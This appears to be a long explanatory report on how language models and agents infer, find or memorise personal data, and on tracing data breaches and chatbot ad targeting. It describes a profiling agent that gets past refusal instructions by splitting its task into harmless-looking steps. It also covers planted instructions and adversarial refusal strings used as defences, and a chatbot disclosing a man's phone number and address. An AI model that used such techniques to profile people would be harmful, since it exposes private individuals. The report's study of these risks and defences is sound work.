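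The model's biggest advantage was its price. It processed 100 sessions in just over two minutes for about 18 cents. A human rater took about two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour, or 223 times as much. At the model's rate, guesses for all 63,864 sessions would cost about $114. Someone spying on users would still have to obtain the advertisements. The researchers suggest that a browser extension with permission to read web pages could collect them. The extensions that Koi caught copying chatbot conversations had that kind of access.

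The volunteers chose to take part and used Facebook on a computer, so they may differ from people who use it only on a phone. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may detect clues that these missed. But no model can infer a trait from material that contains no sign of it.

None of the six traits was a health condition, so the study does not show whether someone could infer diabetes from the advertisements Ruth sees. If glucose-monitor companies target her because of the broker's score, she will see many of their advertisements in her feed. A model given that feed could then infer that she has diabetes, repeating the broker's mistake without access to the broker's file.

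### Profiling a named person with a search agent

An AI agent is a language model that can work through a task in several steps, for example by running a search, reading the results and deciding what to look for next. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave an agent a person's name and main affiliation, such as a university, and had it build a profile from public web pages. They divide what an agent can learn into three levels:

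- **Direct identifiable information** appears openly on a page, like an email address.
- **Contextually inferred information** follows from a single source that does not state it, as Melbourne follows from the hook turn.
- **Aggregated mosaic information** emerges only when someone combines several pieces of information that reveal little separately.

One participant's social media posts show how the mosaic level works. The participant often posted from cafés near work in one city, posted from a second city at weekends, and reviewed expensive restaurants in both. By combining these posts, the agent worked out the person's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The participant confirmed all of this. The 60 people the researchers surveyed rated this level as the most invasive.

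The main test covered 30 people, drawn at random from the first authors of papers at a computer science conference, who had agreed to take part. Human checkers reviewed every item the agent found and removed duplicates and vague entries. They counted a fact as accurate only if it was true and clearly about the right person. On the roughly 30 per cent of items that two checkers both reviewed, they agreed more than 95 per cent of the time. Three doctoral students did the same profiling task by hand, for comparison:

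| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Facts that were accurate | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The paper's headline result, over 90 per cent accuracy in under ten minutes for less than $3 a person, combines figures for different models. The published cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was fast and accurate enough to match the headline figures for time and accuracy, but it refused the task in 30 per cent of runs.

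An accuracy of 93 per cent also means that about seven facts in a profile of 96 are false, and a reader would have to check all 96 to find them. The average combines easy facts, such as a person's publications, with guesses about their private life. GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged from 21 to 100 per cent depending on the category, so the overall figure gives little idea of how often the agent's inferences were right.

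### How far this carries to less visible people

The researchers chose academics partly because their publication lists, university pages and professional profiles make them easy to find. They then repeated the test on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the facts about themselves. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and 92 per cent were accurate.

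The agent had more trouble finding the right web pages. Only 70 per cent of the pages it listed for the volunteers passed the check, compared with almost all of those for the conference authors. A page can fail because it is about someone else, which is especially likely for people with common names. Just one page about a namesake could add the wrong employer, home town and family to a profile.

With an average of 68 facts each, the volunteers as a group were visible online, but the average does not show what happened to the least visible among them. The researchers say half of their main participants were scholars and that the exposure they measured may be an upper bound.

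The study is weak evidence about whether an agent could profile Ruth, who has published nothing and shares her name with many other people. A better test would draw people at random from the general population and report the results separately for those with few pages about them. It would also count how often the agent found nothing and how often it profiled the wrong person.

### Inferring, finding and remembering

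Suppose a chatbot correctly says that Ruth looks after a father with diabetes. It may have inferred this from her posts, found it on a web page, or repeated it from its training data, the text the model learned from. An investigator needs to know which happened, because a web page can lead to whoever published the fact, while an inference may have no earlier source.

The model's own explanation of its claims about a person is poor evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had models sort their claims about a user into statements the user had made, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. The categories are useful, but a person should do the sorting because, according to the paper's subtitle, such self-monitoring "misleads".

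A tester can learn more by controlling what the model has to work with:

| What the model gets | How to interpret the answer |
|---|---|
| Ruth's name, with search turned off | A correct answer comes from memory, or from a guess based on her name |
| Her posts without her name, with search turned off | A correct answer suggests inference, unless the posts were in the training data |
| The same posts with one clue changed | An answer that changes with the clue suggests inference, and one that stays the same may come from memory |
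| Search turned on, with a record of every page it opens | If a page states the fact, the model could simply have found it |

The type of fact can also help show whether a model inferred it. A model might infer Ruth's age from her writing, but a chatbot that gives out her correct phone number has almost certainly found or memorized it.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gives models invented profiles of public figures that contradict the known facts, and uses the names of people who are not notable as a control. If a model gives the known facts about a public figure whatever the profile says, it is relying on memory.

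*Profiling for Pennies* reports a version of the name-only test in which five models, with search turned off, got between 0 and 7 per cent of their facts right. Some refused most of the requests, and a model that refuses may still have memorised facts about the person. DeepSeek V3 provides clearer evidence because it never refused and got no facts right. The agent's success therefore depended on searching the web.

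It is harder to rule out that a model has memorised the test material when that material was once public. Staab and colleagues checked the Reddit comments they used for signs of memorisation and found only a few common links and quotations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a study of how models can identify the people behind anonymous accounts, notes that memory and reasoning are difficult to separate because developers rarely disclose their training data. Outsiders also cannot easily test whether a model learned from a particular text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, reports that existing tests on models' main training data did no better than random guessing under rigorous conditions, although newer methods that combine evidence from many passages are more successful.

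The safest material for an inference test is therefore text that has never been online, or that someone wrote after the model's training ended.

### Rewriting text to remove the clues

People can try to prevent inferences by removing clues before they post. The simplest tools mask names, places and other identifying details. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, compared masking with several kinds of rewriting on Reddit-style posts. They then had a language model infer eight traits from each version. The table shows how often it was right overall, and for three of the traits:

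| Version of the post | All eight traits | Location | Gender | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 59% | 89% | 74% |
| Masked | 41% | 10% | 79% | 76% |
| Paraphrased | 61% | 56% | 86% | 71% |
| Rewritten with feedback from a model playing the attacker | 37% | 16% | 75% | 68% |
| Rewritten by Shen and colleagues' method | 35% | 10% | 73% | 75% |

Paraphrasing barely helped, since a reworded post can still contain the same clue. Masking hid locations well but made the posts awkward to read. Shen and colleagues propose a method that keeps the details a writer needs to make a point and removes other clues. It preserved more of the meaning than the other methods, but on a second set of posts the attacker-feedback method protected privacy better.

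Guessing a person's location often depends on a few telling words, while income and gender can show in their whole way of life. No method in the table did much to hide income. Even with a perfect defence, guesses about gender would be right about half the time, the same as a coin toss.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Its method identifies the words that most influence a model's guess about a person, then rewrites the text around them. With the stronger of two rewriting models, the method cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71 to 27 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68 to 24. An older model's accuracy fell from 74 to 7 per cent on location, but only from 51 to 41 on income.

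The paper also reports accuracy below 5 per cent, but only when the defender adds a string of characters to the post that makes the model refuse to answer. Finding the string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers used this step only on openly released models. A string made for one model also worked on some others. An attacker could still delete the string, or guess at random whenever the model refused. Allowing for such guesses raised the attacker's success rate to between 13 and 16 per cent.

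Some defences leave the clues in place and try to stop the model from using them. *Profiling for Pennies* tested instructions to refuse privacy-invading tasks, but these almost never stopped the agent, which divides the job into small steps that look harmless. The paper also tested planting misleading instructions and false facts in the personal pages that the agent read, which worked at most 0.23 per cent of the time.

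Even perfect rewriting would protect only what Ruth writes herself, not her advertisements, her purchase records or a relative's post about her father.

### Whether people can foresee inferences, or accept them

People can remove a clue only if they notice it. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 American adults read short invented posts, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight traits, and rated how likely each trait was to be inferred. They recognised the exposed trait 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random answers. They did best on location and worst on occupation, and frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

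The researchers then revealed the exposed trait and asked participants to rewrite the post to hide it. Only 28 per cent of the rewrites worked, compared with 50 per cent of ChatGPT's. In a post that mentioned an MBA, one participant hid the writer's qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree", while another removed a different word and left the qualification visible.

Participants mostly paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for replacing a specific detail with a general one and 71 per cent for making the text more ambiguous. The researchers tried to sample equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites for each kind of post, so these rates can show which strategies work better, but they overstate how often each would succeed in practice.

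People object to some inferences more than others. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences and judged 77 per cent accurate. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that were both surprising and intrusive had an average comfort rating of 1.7.

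Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.8 for the AI company, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside services that would act on the user's behalf. Eighteen people who agreed to have their chats analysed cannot represent all users, but the difference suggests that consent to a chatbot's personalisation should not count as consent to advertising.

The accuracy ratings also need some caution, because people easily agree with vague statements about their personality. Participants could spot specific errors more easily. One participant had pasted a job description into ChatGPT, and the model treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Ruth's chat about breakfasts for diabetics could mislead a model in the same way.

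## Establishing where personal data leaked from

A caller who knows that someone in Ruth's house has diabetes may have inferred it or read it in a leaked file. Finding such a file proves little on its own about where the data leaked from, because the file could be a forgery, a repackaged older leak, or a copy that a broker's customer lost. Headlines about leaks also tend to report the number of rows in a file as the number of people.

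### Checking a reported leak

Five checks help to establish what a file is and where it came from:

| Check | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people in the file whether their entries are right | The data describes real people | The entries may come from an older leak |
| Find the newest dates in the file | Nobody can have made this copy before then | Someone may have added new rows to old data |
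| Look for details that only one company held | Which company collected the data | A customer may have lost its own copy |
| Remove repeated rows | How much distinct information there is | Small differences in spelling hide repeats |
| Count people separately from rows | How many people the leak affects | One person may have several identifiers |

People can confirm their entries in a leaked database even if they have never heard of the company it came from. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their email address has appeared in a leak. In *Inside the DemandScience by Pure Incubation Data Breach*, Hunt describes a man named Jason who asked DemandScience, a marketing-data company, about his record. The company found that he was not in its current database. Hunt found him in the leaked one, and Jason confirmed that the entry was accurate. DemandScience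 said that nobody had exploited its "current operational systems" and that the data came from a system it had retired. Both statements can be true, so a company's denial that its current systems were breached doesn't rule it out as the source of a leak.

Location data needs a different test, because its rows often contain an advertising ID but no name. A volunteer can supply their own phone's ID, and the investigator can compare the places and times listed under it with the volunteer's diary. A match confirms the movements but doesn't show which company the data leaked from, because brokers buy from one another and a location broker such as Gravy Analytics may not be the only company with those rows.

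A distinctive field in leaked data can identify the company that compiled the data without showing who exposed it. In 2019 researchers found an open server with 1.2 billion records, some labelled as coming from the broker People Data Labs. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Data Enrichment Exposure From PDL Customer Data Breach*, the broker did not own the server, and a customer had probably failed to secure it. The Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026) nevertheless describes the incident as a breach at People Data Labs, and counts 622 million email addresses as 622 million individuals. BeyondMachines' *Massive 16TB Database Leaks 4.3 Billion Professional Records* describes a database that held ID numbers linked to the sales platform Apollo.io, but nobody has confirmed who owned it or how many people were in it.

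Official breach notices are also worth checking, although many leaks never produce one. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 36 US states require companies to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 publish the reports they receive. The group counted 1,969 breaches in the first half of 2026, affecting at least 343 million people, with anyone affected by several breaches counted once for each. Nearly 80 per cent of that total comes from one breach at the maker of the school software Canvas. In a third of the breaches, the public record did not show the cause.

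### National Public Data and its 2.9 billion records

National Public Data sold personal records to investigators, background-check websites and other data sellers. In April 2024 someone using the name USDoD offered 2.9 billion of its records for $3.5 million, and news reports took this to mean that the data covered nearly three billion people. The seller said it covered everyone in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Hunt points out in *Inside the 3 Billion People National Public Data Breach* that those countries have about 450 million people in total.

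Hunt received two files containing about 2.7 billion rows of names, addresses and Social Security numbers, which US banks and government agencies use to identify people. The first six rows all described one person, with the names in different orders and several addresses in the same city. In a sample of 100 million rows, only 31 per cent had unique Social Security numbers. Hunt applied that share to 2.9 billion rows and estimated that they held 899 million unique numbers, which is still implausibly high.

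Scaling up a sample in this way can greatly overstate the number of people. If a file lists 1,000 people ten times each, a random sample of 100 of its 10,000 rows will contain about 96 different people, because few of the repeats fall in the sample. Applying 96 per cent to the whole file would suggest 9,600 people. A better method is to take every row whose Social Security number ends in, say, 37, count the different numbers, and multiply by 100, because the sample then includes all the repeats of each number.

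There is good evidence that the Social Security files were real. Many people told the news site Bleeping Computer that the files contained correct details about them and their relatives, including relatives who had died. The research group vx-underground found that the files did not include people who had used services that remove their data from brokers. Their absence is what we would expect if the files came from a broker that honours removal requests. This supports the claim that they came from National Public Data, though other brokers honour such requests too.

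A second collection, which circulated later under the company's name, is much more doubtful. It contained 134 million email addresses in more than a thousand mismatched files. Hunt found his own address on 28 rows, next to other people's details and birth years of 1936 and 1967. He guesses that people may have attached the company's name to unrelated data after the first leak became famous, or that the company may have collected data from old leaks itself. Have I Been Pwned's *National Public Data Breach* entry marks the incident as "unverified".

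The Social Security files contained no email addresses, so if Ruth looks herself up and finds her email address listed under this breach, she can't tell from that whether her Social Security number leaked.

### A database that may have been the same leak

In January 2026 the security firm UpGuard found an open database with 2.7 billion records containing Social Security numbers. Pollock (2026), in *Social Insecurity*, suspected that someone had built it from earlier breaches, possibly including National Public Data. The row counts point the same way:

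| | National Public Data files, 2024 | UpGuard's find, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with Social Security numbers | 2,695,681,510 | 2,696,487,451 |
| Rows sampled | 100 million | 2.8 million |
| Unique numbers in the sample | 31% | 52% |

The totals differ by only 0.03 per cent. The difference in the last row is not evidence against a match, because the smaller sample would contain fewer repeats even if the data were the same. Similar totals are only a clue, however, and an investigator would have to compare the individual records to confirm a match.

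Pollock checked the data on two friends. One had four records with three different Social Security numbers, only one of which was correct. The other, who had suffered identity theft, was in the database, but the partner she lived with, who had not suffered it, was absent. Pollock took this difference as evidence that criminals had used the data, but two people are far too few to show that.

Pollock also tried to date the collection by its passwords. "Onedirection", after a band popular in the early 2010s, appeared 5,032 times, while "btsarmy", after the fans of a more recent band, appeared only twice, which suggests a date around 2015. But the passwords and the Social Security numbers were in separate parts of the database, so this dates only the passwords. Pollock's estimate of more than a billion unique Social Security numbers has the same scaling problem as Hunt's, and Pollock also mixed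 up the percentage for names with the percentage for Social Security numbers.

UpGuard never identified the owner. The hosting company passed on its complaint, and the database went offline on 21 January.

### Tracing licence scans to IDScan.net

The best-documented large leak of 2026 came from a company that checks identity documents for other businesses, not from a data broker. On 31 August the journalist Brian Krebs learned of Nexus, a criminal service selling scans of what it said were more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences. Krebs traced the scans by looking for a place that all the victims had in common (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

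Krebs searched the collection for more than a dozen friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine. Their image files had dates and times in the file names, and all nine confirmed that they had travelled on or very close to those dates. The collection contained no passports, which made airports a less likely source, and Krebs had shown a passport, not his licence, at airport security on the date of his own scan. One of the others had not flown recently but was renting a car from Hertz. Krebs and his mother had handed their licences to the same Hertz employee, and the timestamps on their scans were seconds apart.

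Another victim had not rented a car, but a cannabis shop had scanned his licence during the trip. IDScan.net listed Hertz as a customer and had announced a deal with the shop's parent chain. Some of the stolen scans also included infrared and ultraviolet images, which IDScan.net's equipment takes. None of these clues alone would have established the source of the leak. The customer list was unreliable because it included Caesars Entertainment, which said it had stopped using the company in February 2025.

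IDScan.net confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September. The company said an intruder "may have accessed and/or copied" customer information, including names and licence numbers, but did not say how many people were affected. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the notice included an instruction to search engines not to list it, as some brokers' privacy pages have.

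The figure of 153 million comes from Nexus, and eSecurity Planet's *FBI Investigates Dark Web Trove of 153 Million Driver’s Licenses* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed it. Krebs found that an empty search on the seller's website returned about 11.5 million pages of 15 results, or roughly 172 million documents of all kinds. That agrees with the seller's claims, but the count came from the seller's own site. A collection that large is possible, because IDScan.net says it performs more than 21 million checks a month, and the thieves claimed to have been copying data for over a year. Someone who rents a car twice may have two scans in the collection, so the number of people could be well below 153 million.

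A leak at a company that sells personal data may not include the profiles it sells. In March 2026 hackers published what they said were 3.9 million records from LexisNexis. LawNext's *LexisNexis Confirms Data Breach* (2026) reports that these included profile data on about 400,000 users of LexisNexis's services, among them federal judges and government lawyers. The company said the stolen data contained no Social Security numbers or customers' search queries, according to The Paypers' *LexisNexis confirms data breach after hackers leak files*. Nothing in either article suggests that the hackers took the files that its sister company, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, keeps on other people.

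### How chatbot conversations leak

Ruth's chat about breakfasts for diabetics exists in several places, and each could leak. Her browser displays it, the chatbot company stores it, and trackers on the page may receive part of it. If she shares the chat through a public link, a search engine may be able to list it as well. The contents of a leaked file can help to distinguish these routes:

| What the file contains | Most likely route |
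|---|---|
| Chat titles, or prompts without the replies | A tracker on the chatbot's website |
| Whole conversations with several companies' chatbots | A browser extension or other software on the user's device |
| Only chats that people had shared by link | Someone collecting public web pages |
| Many users' prompts, with their account details | The chatbot company's own database |

The browser extensions that Koi caught copying chats belong in the second row. Asking the chatbot company whether it suffered a breach may not uncover this kind of leak, because the extension copies the conversation in the user's browser and the company could truthfully answer no.

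A breach at KomikoAI, which generates comics, is an example of the last row. It exposed about a million email addresses, along with names, posts and users' prompts. Have I Been Pwned notes that the data links prompts to email addresses. Anyone with the data can therefore see what a named person asked for, even if that person never published the result.

Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) reports that a security researcher found more than nine million image files from ClarityCheck, a people-search site, open to the public. The site had told users that their image searches were "private and secure". A second error exposed email addresses and phone numbers. Someone whose face is in the files may never have used the site, because another person could have uploaded the photo.

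Chats are easier to trace than addresses because few companies will hold a question Ruth typed once, while dozens may hold her address. If she recognises her exact wording in the file, it almost certainly contains a copy of her chat. She still has to work out how the copy got there.

### When a chatbot gives out a phone number

A chatbot can also reveal contact details to anyone who asks. For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave one he had used for many years before moving abroad, and an old home address. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, though Perplexity gave his username on the messaging app Signal. When Novak typed in a number that he gives out freely, Gemini correctly named him as the owner.

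ChatGPT probably got the number and address through search. Both were in a PDF of a public-records request that Novak had sent to the FTC in 2016, and the chatbot appeared to have taken them from there. The PDF could also have been in the model's training data, so a stricter test would repeat the question with search turned off. In the name-only test described earlier, models without search got at most 7 per cent of their facts about people right.

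When a chatbot gives out a wrong number, there may not have been a leak. Novak mentions an Israeli software developer who began receiving customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Gemini might have copied the number from an unrelated page, or generated a plausible number that happened to be his. When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number in California, it gave one for a different Matt Novak.

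Memorisation is nevertheless a risk. Du and colleagues describe early experiments in which researchers recovered large amounts of training text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, by having it continue many different openings. Other studies found that models could reveal people's names, addresses and phone numbers. The usual test counts a text as memorised only if the model reproduces it exactly.

More recent research measures how likely a model is to produce a memorised text on each attempt. If that chance is *p*, the chance of seeing the text at least once in *n* independent attempts is

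1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model gives Ruth's number once in a hundred attempts on average, it has about a 95 per cent chance of giving it at least once in 300 attempts. One refusal or wrong answer therefore does not show that the model cannot produce the number. But someone who doesn't already know the number would have no easy way to pick it out from hundreds of wrong answers.

Du and colleagues explain that a model usually processes each text only once in its main training, among a vast number of others. When a company trains a model further on its own records, the collection is much smaller and the model may process it several times, which makes memorisation more likely. An investigator would therefore worry more about a chatbot that a pharmacy had trained on customer records than about a general chatbot.

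How the chatbot got Ruth's number determines what she should do. If it found the number on a web page, she can ask the publisher to remove it. Removal will not help if the model memorised the number, and may not help immediately even if the model did not. Chen and colleagues, who built the profiling agent, describe AI search tools that still showed phone numbers after people had deleted the original posts. They attribute this to the models memorising the numbers, although a saved copy of the page would have the same effect. When they reported such problems to the platforms, only one indicated that it would act.

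### Estimating what broker breaches cost

The Joint Economic Committee Minority, the minority side of a US congressional committee, estimates that identity theft after four large breaches cost American consumers $20.9 billion. Its staff started with a 2016 survey in which 31.7 per cent of people whom a company had told about a breach suffered fraud in the same year. They applied roughly that share to 2017 and reduced it by a tenth each year after that. Their inputs give the following numbers:

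| Breach, with the year used in the estimate | People exposed | Assumed rate of identity theft | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | 147 million | 31.7% | 46.6 million |
| Exactis, 2018 | 230 million | 28.5% | 65.6 million |
| National Public Data, 2023 | 270 million | 16.8% | 45.5 million |
| TransUnion, 2025 | 4.4 million | 13.6% | 0.6 million |
| Total | 651.4 million | | 158.3 million |

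The staff then assumed that between 58 and 69 per cent of victims lost money, depending on the year, and that each of those lost $200:

158.3 million × 0.58 × $200 = $18.4 billion

158.3 million × 0.69 × $200 = $21.8 billion

The published total falls within this range, so the arithmetic holds up. The assumptions are much weaker.

The total of 651 million people is almost twice the US population, so the method counts many people two or three times. It also attributes every fraud among people in a breach to that breach, although some of them would have suffered fraud anyway. If that was true of 10 per cent of the people in the survey, the breaches would account for the other 21.7 percentage points, and the estimate would fall to about $14 billion.

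Exactis, a marketing-data firm, accounts for about 41 per cent of the estimated victims. Meyer (2018), in *A New Data Leak Reportedly Exposed 230 Million Americans’ Personal Information*, reports that a security researcher found its database on a publicly accessible server. Criminals may have found it too, but the researcher's discovery is not evidence that they did. Without Exactis, the estimate would be roughly $12 billion. The figure of 270 million people for National Public Data comes from a local television station's news story, and the leaked files do not give a reliable count.

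Other choices make the estimate too low. The $200 is a median loss, and multiplying a median by the number of victims does not give their total loss. If five people lose $50, $100, $200, $500 and $10,000, multiplying the $200 median by five gives $1,000, but they lost $10,850. The committee's staff acknowledge that total losses are probably far greater than the median implies. They also count fraud only in the year of the breach, although a stolen Social Security number can remain useful for decades.

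These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The breaches could plausibly have caused billions of dollars in losses, but the $20.9 billion figure does not measure those losses. A better estimate would compare fraud among people in a breach with fraud among similar people who were not in it, and use the average loss.

### Why a leak seldom shows where a fraudster got the data

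When stolen payment cards go on sale, banks can usually work out which shop they were stolen from, because the cards share a history of purchases there. In a 2014 post, KrebsOnSecurity explains that data from brokers is harder to trace. Ruth never bought anything from the broker that scored her, and her name and address look much the same in every company's file.

People keep copying data after it leaks. Hunt's *Here's What I'm Telling US Congress about Data Breaches* describes people who trade leaked data for money or collect it as a hobby. Nobody can remove it from circulation, and collectors combine it into new databases. SecurityInfoWatch's *Publicly Exposed Database Contains 676M U.S. Identity Records Including SSNs* reports that a security firm found an open server with about 676 million US identity records.

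A criminal may also get a broker's data without hacking the broker, in which case a search for a leaked file would find nothing. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) investigated a fraud service that sold information from the broker USinfoSearch. A USinfoSearch representative said that the criminals had gained access to one of its clients, and that several fraudsters a month applied for accounts with convincing fake documents.

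Finding a victim's details in a very large leak is weak evidence that the leak caused the fraud. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a fraudster got Ruth's details from the National Public Data leak, and that the leak contains 80 per cent of Americans. Ruth must be in the leak if the fraudster used it, but there was an 80 per cent chance that she would be in it even if the fraudster got her details elsewhere. Finding her there therefore raises the investigator's estimate from 20 per cent to only about 24 per cent.

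An unusual detail is far more informative. Suppose the fraudster misspells Ruth's surname the same way as the leaked file, and someone using another source would have a 1 per cent chance of making the same error. The estimated chance that the fraudster used the leaked file rises from 20 to 96 per cent. The misspelling can't show which copy of the file the fraudster used.

Even a well-documented case can have more than one explanation. The Joint Economic CommitteeMinority describes a woman whose Social Security number was exposed in a data broker's breach, and says scammers used it to open bank accounts in her name. According to the headline of the newspaper article the Minority cites, her ordeal began when someone stole her wallet at a bar.

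A broker can make its own leaks easier to trace by adding a different invented person, with a working phone number, to each client's copy of the data before sending it. If a stranger calls one of those numbers, the broker knows whose copy leaked.

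## Finding out why an advertisement was shown

Ruth asks ChatGPT for quick lunch ideas, and an advertisement for low-sugar meal kits appears below the answer. She has not mentioned diabetes in this conversation, but she once asked the chatbot about breakfasts for diabetics. ChatGPT might have used that earlier chat to choose the advertisement, the meal-kit company might have bought a list of likely diabetics that includes her email address, or the company might advertise to everyone who asks about lunch. The advertisement would look the same in all three cases.

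### What an observer can check

Five kinds of evidence can help, and each leaves something out:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own explanation | Who paid, and a reason the company gives | Whether the company left out other reasons |
| The account's settings | Which data the user lets the platform use | Whether those data affected this advertisement |
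| Network traffic | What the browser sent, and to whom | What the platform then did with it |
| An advertiser account opened as a test | Which kinds of targeting are on sale | Which kinds this advertiser bought |
| A sock-puppet audit | Whether different kinds of account see different advertisements | Why one particular person saw one |

A sock-puppet audit is a test of a platform with invented accounts that differ in chosen traits.

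Before changing any settings, Ruth should save the whole conversation and the advertisement, and note the date, her country and her subscription plan. She will need these details to work out which advertising rules applied, because OpenAI has changed them several times.

She can then open the "About this ad" panel. According to *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026), a guide by Adthena, a company that monitors search advertising, the panel shows who paid for the advertisement and a reason it appeared, such as a match with the topic. That reason may be true but incomplete. For example, a meal-kit advertisement may match a question about lunch, but the company may also have bid more to reach people on its list.

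Ruth's settings show what she has allowed. Turning off personalised advertising does not remove the advertisements, because OpenAI can still match them to the current conversation, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA explains. Opting out of having one's chats used to train a company's models is a separate choice. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) argues that training now matters less than whether prompts can shape the system's understanding of the user.

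If Ruth turns personalisation off, asks the same question again and no longer sees the meal kits, the setting may not be the reason, because advertisements don't appear every time. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and saw advertisements on 25 to 30 per cent of commercial queries. If the chance is one in four and each attempt is independent, Ruth would see no advertisement in five attempts 24 per cent of the time, even if the setting had no effect. Any one company's advertisement is rarer still. A useful test would need many attempts, alternating between the two settings so that a campaign running out of money halfway through would not spoil the comparison.

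### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to logged-in American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. In October it described how its system chooses them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
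2. An index finds advertisements that are close to the conversation. It looks for approximate matches, which is faster than comparing every advertisement but can miss some.
3. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
4. Other software checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. It also applies the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keeps campaigns within their budgets and removes duplicates.
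5. An auction decides which advertisement wins and what the advertiser pays.
6. A last check drops advertisements that seem inappropriate or arrive too late. The winner appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction that a different model has written.

The queries in step 1 can contain an inference about the user. If Ruth asks what her father can eat for lunch, the software might search for "meals for diabetics", which doesn't mention her father. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Advertisers cannot see the queries, and OpenAI is not planning to give them reports on individual prompts, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). The meal-kit company therefore could not tell Ruth which query matched its advertisement.

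The advertiser can tell a person who saw its advertisement what kinds of conversation it asked to target. Advertisers write "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product may be relevant. OpenAI recommends that hints describe what the product is, who might want it and when. According to OpenAI, hints guide the matching but are not strict rules.

Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026), in *CHO-BENCH*, tested such hints on their own ranking systems. They ranked the same advertisements for the same query twice, adding hints to one advertisement the second time. On average, the hints moved it up between about half a place and just over one place, depending on the kind of advertisement and the ranking system. ChatGPT's ranking may respond differently. But if hints work there too, a meal-kit company could reach Ruth by describing its customers as people who manage diabetes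 at home. She would see the advertisement because of what she typed, and the company wouldn't need a broker's list.

Links between a question and an advertisement can be indirect. Zhang and colleagues give a real example in which a user asked ChatGPT how to build muscle, received an answer that discussed protein, and saw an advertisement for high-protein meals. The advertiser might have influenced the answer, or the system could have matched the meals to a conversation that already mentioned protein. OpenAI says that advertisements do not affect answers and that separate models and code produce the two. To test this, an investigator would have to ask the same questions many times on accounts with and without advertising and compare the answers.

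Some advertisements have no apparent link to the conversation. SE Ranking found that one in seven advertisements in its own test was on the wrong topic (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). An unrelated advertisement is therefore weak evidence that the advertiser knows something about the user.

### How the auction works

OpenAI's help page for advertisers describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a common version, the system multiplies each bid by a score for relevance, and the highest result wins. The winner pays only as much as it needed to bid to beat the runner-up. With invented numbers:

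| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal-kit company | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Supermarket | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The meal-kit company wins although it bid less. It pays

2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50

for a click.

The result depends on who else is bidding at that moment. If the meal-kit company had used up its budget for the day, Ruth would have seen the supermarket's advertisement, even if she had asked the same question and nothing about her had changed. OpenAI's reports to advertisers cover how often an advertisement was shown and clicked, spending and sales, so even the winning advertiser isn't told which rivals it beat or what scores they received.

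### Which data about a user may affect the choice

Published accounts differ on what OpenAI uses to choose advertisements, partly because they describe different dates. Adthena's guide from March mentions matching by topic. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026), which reviewed OpenAI's documents as they stood in May, reports that relevance to the conversation is the main factor, but that personalised advertisements may also draw on past chats and the user's responses to earlier advertisements. EconoTimes' account from October describes only the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the model uses several turns of a chat to interpret what a user wants, so something Ruth typed ten minutes earlier in the same chat could matter.

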